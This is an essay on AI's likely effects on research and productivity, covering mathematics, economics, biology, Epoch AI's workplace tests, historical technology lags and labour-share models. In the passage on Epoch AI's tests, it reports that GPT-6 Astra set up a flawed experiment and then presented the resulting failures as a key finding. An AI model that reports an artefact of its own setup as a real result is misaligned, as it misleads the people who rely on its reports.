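A computer can check a proof, so wrong ones are easy to discard. A success rate of 9% means about eleven attempts for each result, which is practical when an attempt takes a few hours of computing and thousands can run at once, but would be impractical if each took a year in a laboratory. Automatic checking also helps in training, because a company can train a model on millions of attempted proofs and reward the ones that pass.

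In Benjamin Jones's terms, the bottlenecks are now the human work of choosing worthwhile questions and understanding the answers. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the roughly 40 pages of summaries in OpenAI's guide to the 722 manuscripts. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of their own favourite problems.

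None of these results is likely to raise living standards directly. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so anyone with a practical use for it could already have relied on it. Industrial programs for solving 3-SAT already handle many large cases well, because real cases are seldom the hardest. Pure mathematics does sometimes have practical uses, as when cryptographers in the 1970s built encryption on prime numbers, but people had studied primes for more than two thousand years by then.

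The results might matter more for what they imply about other work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, thinks the methods should make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, including improving AI itself. Yudkowsky also points out that a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters still expected it around 2035. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability won't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Both could be right if quick gains on work that a computer can score do not spread far beyond it, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest.

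### Economics, where no program can certify the answer

Economists, like mathematicians, can do their analysis on a computer, so comparing the two fields helps show how much AI research depends on a reliable way to check results, apart from any need for a laboratory. David Yanagizawa-Drott of the University of Zurich runs a project in which AI agents estimate the effects of government policies from public data and write papers on the results. He and a colleague ran an AI checker on 1,000 of the papers. It found errors in all of them and at least one severe error in 842, according to an Economist article republished by Hindustan Times.

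For comparison, The Economist and a research-checking firm examined 100 papers by human economists and found a grave error in about one in ten. The comparison is rough because the checks differed. It also favours the human economists, because all 100 of their papers had passed review by editors and referees at the field's top five journals, while the AI papers had not been reviewed. Even so, it is hard to explain such a large gap by refereeing alone.

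Quick and easy repeated attempts help AI a great deal in mathematics but do harm in economics. An AI can analyse the same data in hundreds of ways until something looks statistically significant, and a false finding produced this way looks just like a true one. Nic Fishman of Harvard and Gabriel Sekeres of Cornell calculated that guarding against this would take a reader about 50 extra checks on a human author's paper and about 7,000 on an AI agent's.

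AI does much better when someone else has set the question and the method. Benjamin Kohler of ETH Zürich and colleagues had AI redo 48 social-science studies from the raw data and a description of the method. When its results differed from the published ones, the AI and the original researchers were at fault about equally often, and with better models the researchers' share of the errors was larger. AI may therefore already be useful to economists for checking other people's work, which would be valuable in a field where one in ten of the best papers has a serious error.

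### Laboratory biology

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's biologists gave AI agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked them to find interesting new ones in databases of gene sequences. The agents wrote their own search software. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed those to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. CRISPR has a similar layout, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the system might be a new way to edit genes.

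Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he had been studying the same system for years. He first came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He had also used Claude for much of his work and had shown it drafts of his dissertation. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not see those conversations. It had acknowledged from the start that earlier researchers had found the enzyme itself, and claimed only to have discovered the pattern beside it, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*

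Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of taking his work on purpose. He thinks it more likely that its scientists guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and Anthropic did not publish its exact prompts. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI can choose a research direction in biology, but better evidence of its speed, because Anthropic says an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for the same search.

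The value of that speed depends on how long the rest of the work takes. Nobody has yet published what the system does, and Mestre's group was still preparing its findings after about four years of work. If the search takes two months of a four-year project, an instant search shortens the project by about 4%. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London thinks robots are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off experiments that a good student manages almost by instinct.

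AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, has been available long enough for researchers to study its effect on biology. A protein's shape helps biologists work out what the protein does, but finding it by experiment can take months or years. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarises a study by Hill and Stein of what happened after AlphaFold's second version came out. Basic research on proteins whose shapes had not been worked out before increased relative to research on proteins whose shapes were already known.

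The comparison is sensible because AlphaFold supplied much more new information about the first group. It shows that a prediction can change which experiments biologists run. But it measures a relative change, which could come from scientists moving between proteins as well as from scientists getting more done, and it covers only basic research. AlphaFold also needed decades of measured protein shapes to learn from, and few other parts of biology have a comparable collection.

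In their papers, biologists now acknowledge using general-purpose language models almost as often as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, and they use the language models mainly for reading the literature, writing and coding (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Those tasks take up a good deal of a scientist's week, but they seldom hold up experiments.

### More papers on fewer topics

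At first sight, publication records suggest that AI makes scientists more productive. Hao and colleagues (2026) examined natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 in *Nature* and found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not. AI users also received more citations and had earlier chances to lead a team. Across the same body of work, the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63%.

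Ambitious scientists in well-funded groups are more likely to take up a new method and would have published more anyway, so the threefold difference does not mean that AI triples anyone's output. Paper counts are also a poor measure of discovery when AI makes papers easier to write. The *Journal of Political Economy* plans to charge up to $500 per submission in 2027 to discourage low-quality papers.

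The narrowing is small, but it counts against the hope that AI will open up neglected subjects. The likely cause is what economists call the streetlight effect, in which scientists who use AI choose subjects with plentiful data because AI works best there. AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect because it produced the missing data. Whether AI broadens or narrows research may depend on whether it fills gaps in what people know or learns from existing papers and measurements.

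Theorists disagree about whether advances in AI will make research bolder. Bazzichi and colleagues model firms that choose how dissimilar the ideas they combine should be. Combinations of dissimilar ideas fail more often but give better products when they work. AI makes such ideas easier to combine, so firms at first take more risks. But AI also helps their rivals, and past a certain level of automation new products may go out of date so quickly that risky projects are no longer profitable. Joshua Gans concludes nearly the opposite in two 2025 papers, where limited AI draws scientists to familiar areas and only very capable AI takes them further. Bazzichi and colleagues vary the share of tasks that AI does, while Gans varies how capable the AI is, and nobody has yet tested either prediction on real firms.

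### Whole projects

Tests of single tasks overstate how much research AI can do, because a project can fail at any stage. Epoch AI therefore tested AI on its own staff's work. It gave six leading models 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic, drafting a short research article and planning a study. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get, and had one attempt with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

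*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch AI applies to its staff. A manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. An error like this is far more damaging than its share of the marks suggests, because it invalidates the conclusion of the whole experiment.

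In a new round in November with newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but again no model met the staff standard on any task (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Two Claude models did match a hired contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they had difficulty identifying the most important findings.

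The test hides progress when tasks that AI can do are removed. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and it now partly automates that step. If every such task is dropped, only tasks that AI cannot do will remain. The rise from 65% to 82% between Anthropic's two models, about a month apart, is a better guide to the pace of progress.

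Freelance work shows a similar pattern of low success and quick improvement. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole paid projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a professional's. When the index first appeared, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for the best model, Claude Fable 5, which is now several versions old.

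Software is the field where researchers can best compare the work AI does with the final output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. The 30% rise is roughly what one would expect if writing code took a little over a third of the time needed for a release and the other work did not speed up. That work includes deciding what to build, reviewing and testing the code, and persuading people to use it.

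Poor code does not seem to explain the gap. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He and colleagues (2026), followed 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer did double, and the company did not end up reversing a larger share of them. The title suggests that the delay came from human review. Companies may learn to review code faster, or let AI do it, so the 30% may not last. But programmers took up AI earlier than laboratory scientists did and face fewer physical delays, so biology could see a similar gap.

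### The materials study that MIT disowned

For a few months, economists thought they had direct evidence that AI speeds up invention in a physical science. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at MIT, described a large American company that had given an AI tool for designing materials to more than a thousand of its scientists, one randomly chosen group at a time. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more prototypes of new products. The best scientists reportedly gained most, because they could tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing.

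Newspapers and economists cited the paper widely, and Acemoglu and David Autor, both economists at MIT, praised it. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in where the data came from or in the research, and asked the site hosting the paper to remove it. Acemoglu and Autor also said they had no confidence in the work. The author had already left the university.

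The loss matters because the paper claimed to have followed an AI tool through a working laboratory, compared scientists who had it with scientists who did not yet, and counted patents and prototypes as well as ideas. The evidence from Hao and colleagues has no such comparison group, and the evidence on AlphaFold stops well short of products. So the size of any gain in the physical sciences is unknown, as is whether AI helps the best scientists most. MIT's verdict doesn't show that the gain is zero. Companies use AI to propose new materials, including some for batteries and solar cells, and it may well help them.

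### What would settle it

If finished results arrived faster in fields that need experiments, that would settle the question. A finished result is one that AI can't produce more of just by writing, such as a biological system whose function two laboratories have confirmed or a material that someone has made and tested. The randomised trial of laboratories that would measure σ could also settle the question, if it recorded how long each laboratory took to get from a question to a confirmed answer. The MIT paper described a similar experiment inside one company, and someone could now run that experiment and make the data public.

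The competing views make different predictions about how much AI will speed up research. Amodei's compressed century requires confirmed discoveries in biology to come about ten times as fast. If experiments limit the pace of research, AI should shorten the reading, planning and analysis but reduce the total time only a little. An intermediate speedup, such as a doubling, would fit Benjamin Jones's calculations for a laboratory where machines do a moderate share of the work.

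The enzyme system could provide an early indication. It is now roughly where CRISPR was in the 1980s, about twenty years before biologists showed that CRISPR defends bacteria against viruses. Biologists have much better tools today, so a quick answer for one system would prove little about AI. Companies also have an incentive to announce their successes and keep quiet about the rest. Anthropic could avoid this selective reporting by publishing what becomes of all 20 candidates its agents shortlisted.

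## How electricity, antibiotics and computers raised living standards

A new gene-editing enzyme helps patients only after someone turns it into a treatment and gets it to them. Past inventions suggest how long that can take. American factories could buy electric power from the 1880s but gained little from it until the 1920s. Businesses had used computers for more than forty years before national productivity growth clearly picked up. Antibiotics, by contrast, cut death rates within a few years of reaching doctors.

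### Electricity and the rebuilt factory

Thomas Edison's company began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used electricity to run machines in 1883, according to Devine in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. The table combines Devine's figures for the spread of electric motors with an index of American factory workers' hourly output.

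| Year | Share of factory machine power from electric motors | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Rise over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | 27% |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 72% |

Productivity growth actually slowed a little in each of the first three decades in which motors spread. Then it jumped.

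Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel drove a whole factory. It turned long steel shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to each machine. The shafts turned from morning to night even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop everything. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work went in.

Factory owners at first bought one large motor to turn the same shafts, and in some textile mills a single motor drove more than a thousand looms. This saved some fuel, but *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites an estimate that energy made up only 0.5% to 3% of production costs. From the 1890s some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The large gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor and there are no shafts. Owners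 could then build lighter, single-storey factories and place machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved straight through. Old buildings could also benefit, as when the US Government Printing Office fitted in 40 more presses after it electrified.

Economists know this story mainly through the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990; a dynamo is an electric generator), which compares people disappointed by computers with someone looking at American factories in 1900. Electric motors then supplied less than 5% of factory power, and they took about two more decades to reach half. Anyone who judged electricity by the productivity figures of 1900 would have dismissed it far too early.

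*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) explains that much of the delay came from waiting for old factories to wear out, since it didn't pay to scrap a steam-powered plant that still worked. Electricity was also expensive. Its price, after inflation, fell only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, but about 10% a year between 1912 and 1920, as large regional power companies replaced small local ones. When investment boomed in the 1920s, firms could build new plants designed around cheap power and separate motors.

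There is also a purely arithmetical reason for late gains, which David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, mentions. Suppose a new method halves the cost of production and spreads along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If a share *s* of output uses it, productivity grows in proportion to

s × (1 − s) / (2 − s)

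Productivity growth is highest when *s*, the share of output that uses the new method, is about 59%. When the share is only 10%, productivity growth is little more than a quarter of its peak. So a technology can spread very fast in percentage terms in its early years and still do little for the economy as a whole.

### How much of the surge was electricity

Damron tested electricity's effect on individual factories, using reports that North Carolina collected from 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Mills that switched raised output per worker by about 10% compared with mills that did not. Because Damron measured the change within each mill over time, the result does not simply reflect well-run mills being more likely to buy motors, though management could still have improved when the power supply changed.

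Extra machinery and power explain little of the gain, and mills did not start making better cloth or running more night shifts. Damron concludes that the mills must have gained by rearranging their work. Mills that ran on electricity alone were also much more productive than those that used it alongside steam or water, as one would expect if the old shafts got in the way.

Damron also found signs of what kept other factories from adopting electricity. Outside textiles, factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity than those more than 70 km away, but factories 30 to 70 km away were not more likely to have it than those farther out. Corporations adopted it more often than individual owners or partnerships, mostly because they had more capital. Among the cotton mills, those with steam engines switched more readily than those with water wheels, which had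 cost a lot to install.

A gain of 10% is small next to the surge of the 1920s. If every cotton mill that switched gained that much, the whole industry would have become about 8% more productive in two decades, whereas American manufacturing became 72% more productive in one. Part of the difference is that new factories could get the full benefit of electricity and old mills could not. The labor market also changed. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before, according to David and Wright. This gave employers good reason to hire more carefully and use workers better. Damron cites studies that credit electrification with between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing TFP in the 1920s, which seems a fair range.

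Other countries got less consistent results from electricity. Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared the United States with Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general productivity bonus from electric power. Electricity made a productivity surge possible, but whether a country had one seems to have depended on other conditions there.

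Even in the United States, the surge was mostly in factories. Over the decade, TFP rose 76% in manufacturing, 22% (about 2% a year) in the private economy as a whole, and only 14% on farms. Many families waited longer for electricity at home. In 1930, nearly half a century after Edison's first power stations opened, only a tenth of American farms had it.

### Computers and a surge that ended

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour had been growing only about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s, according to the San Francisco Fed (2015), although businesses were rapidly buying computers. Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox.

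One answer is that there were still too few computers to matter. In his 2000 paper David cites estimates that they supplied about 0.6% of the services that American businesses got from all their equipment in 1979, 5% in 1985 and 14% in 1990. So when Solow was writing, computers had spread about as far as electric motors had in the first years of the century. David also cites another study, which estimated that hardware and software added only about a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth between 1987 and 1993.

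The gains from computers also depended on how firms used them. Offices bought personal computers but mostly kept their old procedures, because they started with the uses that were easiest to organise. Staff had to keep learning new versions of programs, many with features that few people needed. Some benefits were also missing from official statistics. For example, an airline that let customers book by telephone at any hour made booking more convenient, but this did not raise measured output.

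Growth then picked up, with output per hour rising 3.3% a year between 1996 and 2004, according to Gordon and Sayed (2024). The Bureau of Labor Statistics records a peak of 4.3% in 2002. David had argued since 1989 that a recovery was likely, but in early 2000 he was still cautious about whether the improvement would last.

The productivity surge from information technology did not last. The San Francisco Fed reported in 2015 that the boost had vanished over the previous decade, and Gordon and Sayed calculate that productivity grew 1.1% a year between 2010 and 2019, the slowest of any decade on record. The surge still left Americans better off. If output per hour had kept growing at 1.5% a year through the eight years of the surge, it would have been about 13% lower by the end. But this was a one-time gain, and growth then slowed. The surge of the 1920s, by contrast, began a period of fast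 growth that lasted until the 1970s, according to David and Wright.

Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist, points out that a computer on an ordinary desk today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but productivity has not risen in proportion.

### The productivity J-curve

Computers may have followed the productivity J-curve, which arises because official statistics count what a firm spends on reorganising but not the new way of working this creates. Suppose a company's 100 employees each process 100 orders a week. If ten of them spend a year redesigning the work around new software, the company processes 9,000 orders a week instead of 10,000, and measured productivity falls 10%. The next year all 100 employees process orders again, and with the new system they handle 11,500 a week. Measured productivity rises 28% that year,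 but the true improvement from the old system to the new one is 15%.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, estimate that counting this kind of hidden investment associated with computer hardware and software would make the level of American TFP 15.9% higher than the official figure at the end of 2017. In a 2018 version, they put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004. They find the strongest effect for software.

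These numbers are big enough to change the history of productivity in the computer age, but most of the slowdown after 2004 was probably real. The gap grew by about 0.3 percentage points a year between the two dates, while growth in output per hour fell by about 2 points. Hidden investment was also building up before 2004, so correcting for it raises growth before the slowdown as well as during it.

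An unimportant technology would also produce weak early figures, so judging AI requires other evidence, such as whether firms that finished reorganising did better than those that did not. Damron found that they did in cotton mills.

### Antibiotics and the short delay

Sulfa drugs are less famous than penicillin, but they came earlier and researchers have measured their effect more carefully. In 1932 Gerhard Domagk, a scientist at the German company Bayer, found that a red dye cured infected mice. He published the result in 1935, and French researchers soon showed that the active part was sulfanilamide, a compound first made in 1908. Nobody could patent it, so many companies sold it cheaply. American doctors were using it widely by 1937.

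Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith (2010), in *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality*, estimate how many lives sulfa drugs saved in the United States between 1937 and 1943. Death rates were already falling before 1937, so simply comparing 1937 with 1943 would overstate the drugs' effect. They therefore used time trends and a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in a group affected by a treatment with the change over the same years in an unaffected group.

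| Cause of death | Fall due to sulfa drugs, 1937–1943 |
|---|---|
| Childbirth and pregnancy | 24% to 36% |
| Pneumonia | 17% to 32% |
| Scarlet fever | 52% to 65% |
| All causes | 2% to 3% |

One family of drugs raised American life expectancy by 0.4 to 0.7 years over six years. Americans have gained about 35 years of life expectancy since 1870, so the drugs added about as much as two or three years of progress at the average rate. That is impressive for a cheap pill, but much of the total gain came from other sources. Life expectancy had already risen from about 47 in 1900 to about 60 in 1937, largely because of cleaner water, better food and public health work.

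Penicillin took longer because it was hard to make. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould was killing bacteria in one of his dishes, but he could not purify the substance responsible. Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford took up the problem about a decade later. They cured infected mice in 1940 and treated their first patient in early 1941, who improved but died after the supply ran out. The American government and drug companies then worked out how to grow the mould in huge tanks, and US production rose more than 300-fold between 1943 and 1945. The American death rate from syphilis fell by about three-quarters between 1947 and 1957.

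Once the drugs existed in quantity, almost nothing else had to change. Doctors already knew how to recognise pneumonia and scarlet fever, and hospitals did not have to be rebuilt or staff retrained. Patients took a short course and often recovered within days, so they and their doctors needed little persuading. Even so, Jayachandran and colleagues found that sulfa drugs benefited white Americans more than Black Americans, probably in part because Black patients had less access to doctors.

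Weak regulation made delivery faster but also let dangerous products reach patients. In 1937 an American company dissolved sulfanilamide in a poisonous solvent, and the product killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies show their drugs were safe before selling them, and in 1962 it also required proof that they worked. A new antibiotic today would have to go through years of trials that the sulfa drugs did not, so the two-year gap between Domagk's paper and widespread use is a poor guide to how quickly AI-designed drugs could reach patients.

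Antibiotic discovery later slowed. Most of the major antibiotics of the 1940s and 1950s came from soil microbes, and companies that kept looking there mostly found the same compounds again. Between the early 1960s and 2000 they introduced no major new class. Bacteria also evolve resistance, so part of the research effort only replaces drugs that have stopped working. New antibiotics sell poorly because doctors try to hold them in reserve. Some researchers hope AI can find new classes, but that would not improve sales.

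### What filled the time between invention and gain

| Invention | First usable | Clear gain | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in factories | 1883 | 1920s | Better motors, power lines, new factory buildings |
| Computers in business | early 1950s | 1995–2004 | Cheaper machines, software, new ways of working |
| Sulfa drugs | 1935 | 1937–1943 | Very little |
| Penicillin | 1941 | mid-1940s | Learning to produce it in bulk |

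These cases suggest that the delay depends mainly on how much people have to rebuild around an invention before it works well. A pill fits into the existing medical system, but putting a motor on every machine requires a different factory, a cheap power supply and managers who have rethought how the work should flow.

It is easy to fit a rule to three cases that differ this neatly, so a fourth is a useful test. The smallpox vaccine also required little of doctors, yet it took nearly two centuries to reach everyone who needed it, so a technology that requires little rebuilding can spread quickly but doesn't always.

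The rule also doesn't cover how large an invention's benefits are. The slow inventions probably raised incomes more than antibiotics did, because people reorganised so much of the economy around them. Antibiotics did more for health in a shorter time, but little of that gain showed up in GDP.

### Whether AI is different

In Charles Jones's view, none of these inventions (electricity, antibiotics or computers) lifted growth above 2% for long, so anyone who thinks AI will do so bears the burden of proof. The usual reply is that electricity and penicillin could not do research. Computers weaken that reply because they took over most of the calculation in science, and engineers used them to design better computers, a small version of the feedback loop in the explosive-growth models. Conversable Economist quotes Jones making the same point about better scientific instruments, which automated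 some research tasks without any visible effect on the long-run growth rate.

Earlier machines never took over most of the tasks in research, including deciding what to try next. In the models, partial automation gives a modest boost and near-complete automation can give a huge one, so a century of partial automation neither rules out nor supports a different result from near-complete automation. The history is a much better guide to what happens after the research is done.

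Electricity's delay can be divided roughly into a period of invention and a period of adoption. According to David, the main technical pieces of a universal power supply, including long-distance transmission, were in place by about 1902 or 1903, some twenty years after Edison's first power stations. The productivity surge began about sixteen years later. Perfect AI researchers in 1882 might have removed most of the first period, but they would have done much less to shorten the second, when owners were waiting for cheaper power and for their old factories to wear out. With penicillin, most of the seventeen years between Fleming's discovery and large-scale production passed before anyone had a purified drug, and better researchers, or simply more interested ones, could have saved much of that time.

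Faster research should therefore help most with inventions like penicillin, where people are ready to use a new substance or design once it is found. It should help least where the science is already good enough and the remaining work is to build things or persuade people to use them.

### Whether AI is spreading faster

People have adopted AI quickly. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, and found that 39% had used generative AI (the kind that writes text or makes images). They estimate that the internet had reached about 20% two years after it became a mass-market product, and personal computers about 20% after three. The comparison slightly favors AI because its users already owned the computers and phones it runs on. That is still a real advantage over electricity,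 which people could use at home only after their houses were wired.

David's work on computers is a reason to be careful with such comparisons. He found that computers had spread at about the same rate as the electric motors that drove individual machines and tools, which had done most to raise productivity. Those motors' share grew 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, and computers' share grew 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997. Computers did spread faster than electric motors as a whole, which took 25 years to go from about 0.5% to 38% of factory power. Computers made the same climb as a share of equipment services in about 18 years, and some economists in the 1990s thought the difference in speed made the comparison with electricity useless.

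The equivalent for AI would be a count of firms that have rebuilt their work around it, rather than of people who have tried a chatbot. Nobody has a good one, but Carollo and colleagues found little or no AI use in most American firms, which suggests that the count would be low. People still had to review everything at the software company that doubled its proposed code changes, so the company looks, so far, like a factory that bought an electric motor but kept its drive shafts. Damron's evidence from mills suggests that partly converted firms should expect only a small part of the eventual gain.

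The rebuilding could go faster this time. Software is easier to replace than a four-storey mill, and AI can help to rewrite it. The cost of getting a given result from AI has also been falling far faster than the price of electric power ever did. New firms can start without old procedures, as new factories did in the 1920s. But some of the slow parts are still physical, such as building power lines and data centres. Others depend on people, because managers have to give up control of a process, some customers want to talk to a person, and regulators have to write new rules.

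One sign of whether AI is following the path of electricity is how widely productivity improves. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of American manufacturing industries in the 1920s. The one exception, transport equipment, had already done very well in the decade before. In the 1970s and 1980s, by contrast, gains came in a few scattered industries. If AI is following electricity's path, its early gains will also be scattered, and broad gains will come when most firms have changed how they work. However, David warned against using the old timeline to predict dates, and he thought that nothing guaranteed a surge at all.

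## Who would gain from faster growth

When American factories became more productive in the 1920s, their workers' pay rose too, but nothing guarantees that this will happen again. Higher output raises living standards only for the people who receive some of it. It can reach them through higher wages or lower prices for the things they buy.

Workers' total income from work equals output multiplied by the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year and workers receive 60% of it. If AI doubles output, and with it average income, while the labour share halves, workers receive 30% of $200 billion, the same $60 billion as before. The income of the owners of machines, land and companies rises from $40 billion to $140 billion.

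Workers may even be worse off than they would have been without AI. If the doubling took ten years, ordinary growth of 2% a year at the old labour share would have raised their income to about $73 billion. *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), an article on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calculates how far the labour share could fall over ten years before workers as a group were worse off than without AI. If AI raised growth to 5% a year, the share could fall from 60% to about 45%, and at 10% growth it could fall to 28%.

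In a scenario the blog bases on Amodei's forecasts, growth reaches 10% but workers' share of income falls to 22.9%, and compensating them for the loss would take a transfer of 5.3% of GDP. Weaker AI could be harder to deal with. If growth rose only to 2.1% and workers' share fell to 56.6%, the transfer would be 2.7% of GDP, almost three times what AI had added to the economy.

### When machines can do all the work

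Trammell and Korinek show that the labour share can fall towards zero. In their simplest economy, where machines produce A × K and workers produce B × L, the labour share is

B × L / (A × K + B × L)

The number of workers, L, stays fixed while the number of machines, K, keeps growing. Suppose workers produce $100 billion a year, machines produce $50 billion, and the stock of machines grows 15% a year. The labour share starts at 67%, falls to 11% after twenty years and is below 1% after forty. By then the economy is 90 times as large, while workers still earn $100 billion a year.

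That result assumes that machines are perfect substitutes for people. If people remain even slightly different from machines, a growing stock of machines makes their work more valuable, and wages rise quickly even as labour's share of income falls towards zero. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. Immigrants with the same skills as the locals leave wages unchanged once the economy has added enough equipment for everyone, while those with different skills raise the locals' total pay, although some locals earn less.

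Wages could still fall because workers need equipment, and very good robots draw investment away from it. A delivery company might buy robots instead of new vans for its drivers. In Trammell and Korinek's example, wages rise only if workers' productivity grows faster than α/(1−α) times the growth in robots' productivity, where α is the share of income that equipment earns in the part of the economy that still employs people. If α is a third, workers' productivity must grow more than half as fast as robots' for wages to rise. If robots' productivity grows 10% a year and workers' grows 2%, wages fall by 3% a year.

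The other reason is that land and raw materials are limited. If machines are perfect substitutes for people and compete with them for the same land, wages fall towards zero. But if land earns 5% of income, Trammell and Korinek's condition implies that wages still rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is below 20. People would have to be almost interchangeable with machines before scarce land lowered their wages.

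Much depends on whether some human work stays distinct from machine work. Korinek suggests that people may still want other people for childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the supervision of AI. Total spending on horses never approached zero after cars replaced them, so an outdated service can keep some customers. But steady total spending may not help a typical worker much, because it could go to a small number of admired performers.

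### How displaced workers can gain

Benjamin Jones argues in AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) that machines could take most of today's jobs and leave workers better off. His main example is farming, which employed 80% to 90% of American workers in the eighteenth century and employs less than 2% now, yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher. Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing, packaging and shops, which all need people. Machines have made harvesting so cheap that it accounts for little of the price.

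Jones concludes that if AI takes workers' jobs, they should want it to do those jobs far better than they did. To see why in the weak-link model, suppose people do every task, σ is 0.5, and machines then take over half the tasks. The displaced workers move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there.

| Cost of a machine compared with a worker doing the same job | Labour share afterwards | Real wage compared with before |
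|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 1.0 times |
| A quarter | 67% | 1.8 times |
| A hundredth | 91% | 3.3 times |
| Nothing | 100% | 4 times |

If machines are barely cheaper than people, machine owners receive half of national income and half of all workers have to change jobs, while wages stay the same. Everyone who works becomes much richer if the machines are nearly free.

The table assumes that people can change jobs, which Jones calls a serious caveat. In 1830 English farm labourers rioted after threshing machines took away their winter work, but areas with other jobs had few riots or none. Workers can also adjust to gradual change more easily than to sudden layoffs. Jones accepts that if machines did everything, which he thinks is a long way off, their owners would receive almost all income, and who shared it would depend on politics.

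In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Anthropic Institute, 2026), Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues add the difficulty of changing jobs to a model of the American economy up to 2030. In their extreme scenario, which they do not present as a forecast, AI does almost half of today's office and professional work by 2030. GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, but the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. Total pay is therefore almost exactly the same as without AI, and the owners of capital receive the entire gain.

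In this scenario, office and professional workers earn 11.5% less than they would have without AI, and 18% of them are unemployed. Wages in all other occupations, such as construction and electrical work, are 34% higher because those workers are scarce. The government could keep office workers' total income from falling by transferring about 9% of GDP to them, and everyone else would still be more than 20% better off. Korinek and colleagues say no government has ever made transfers that large in response to new technology.

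Wages also depend on how easily the economy can add machines and buildings. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9% below its path without AI if their supply is very limited, and 30% above it if their supply is unlimited. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so the gains for electricians and builders could shrink if robots became able to do their jobs.

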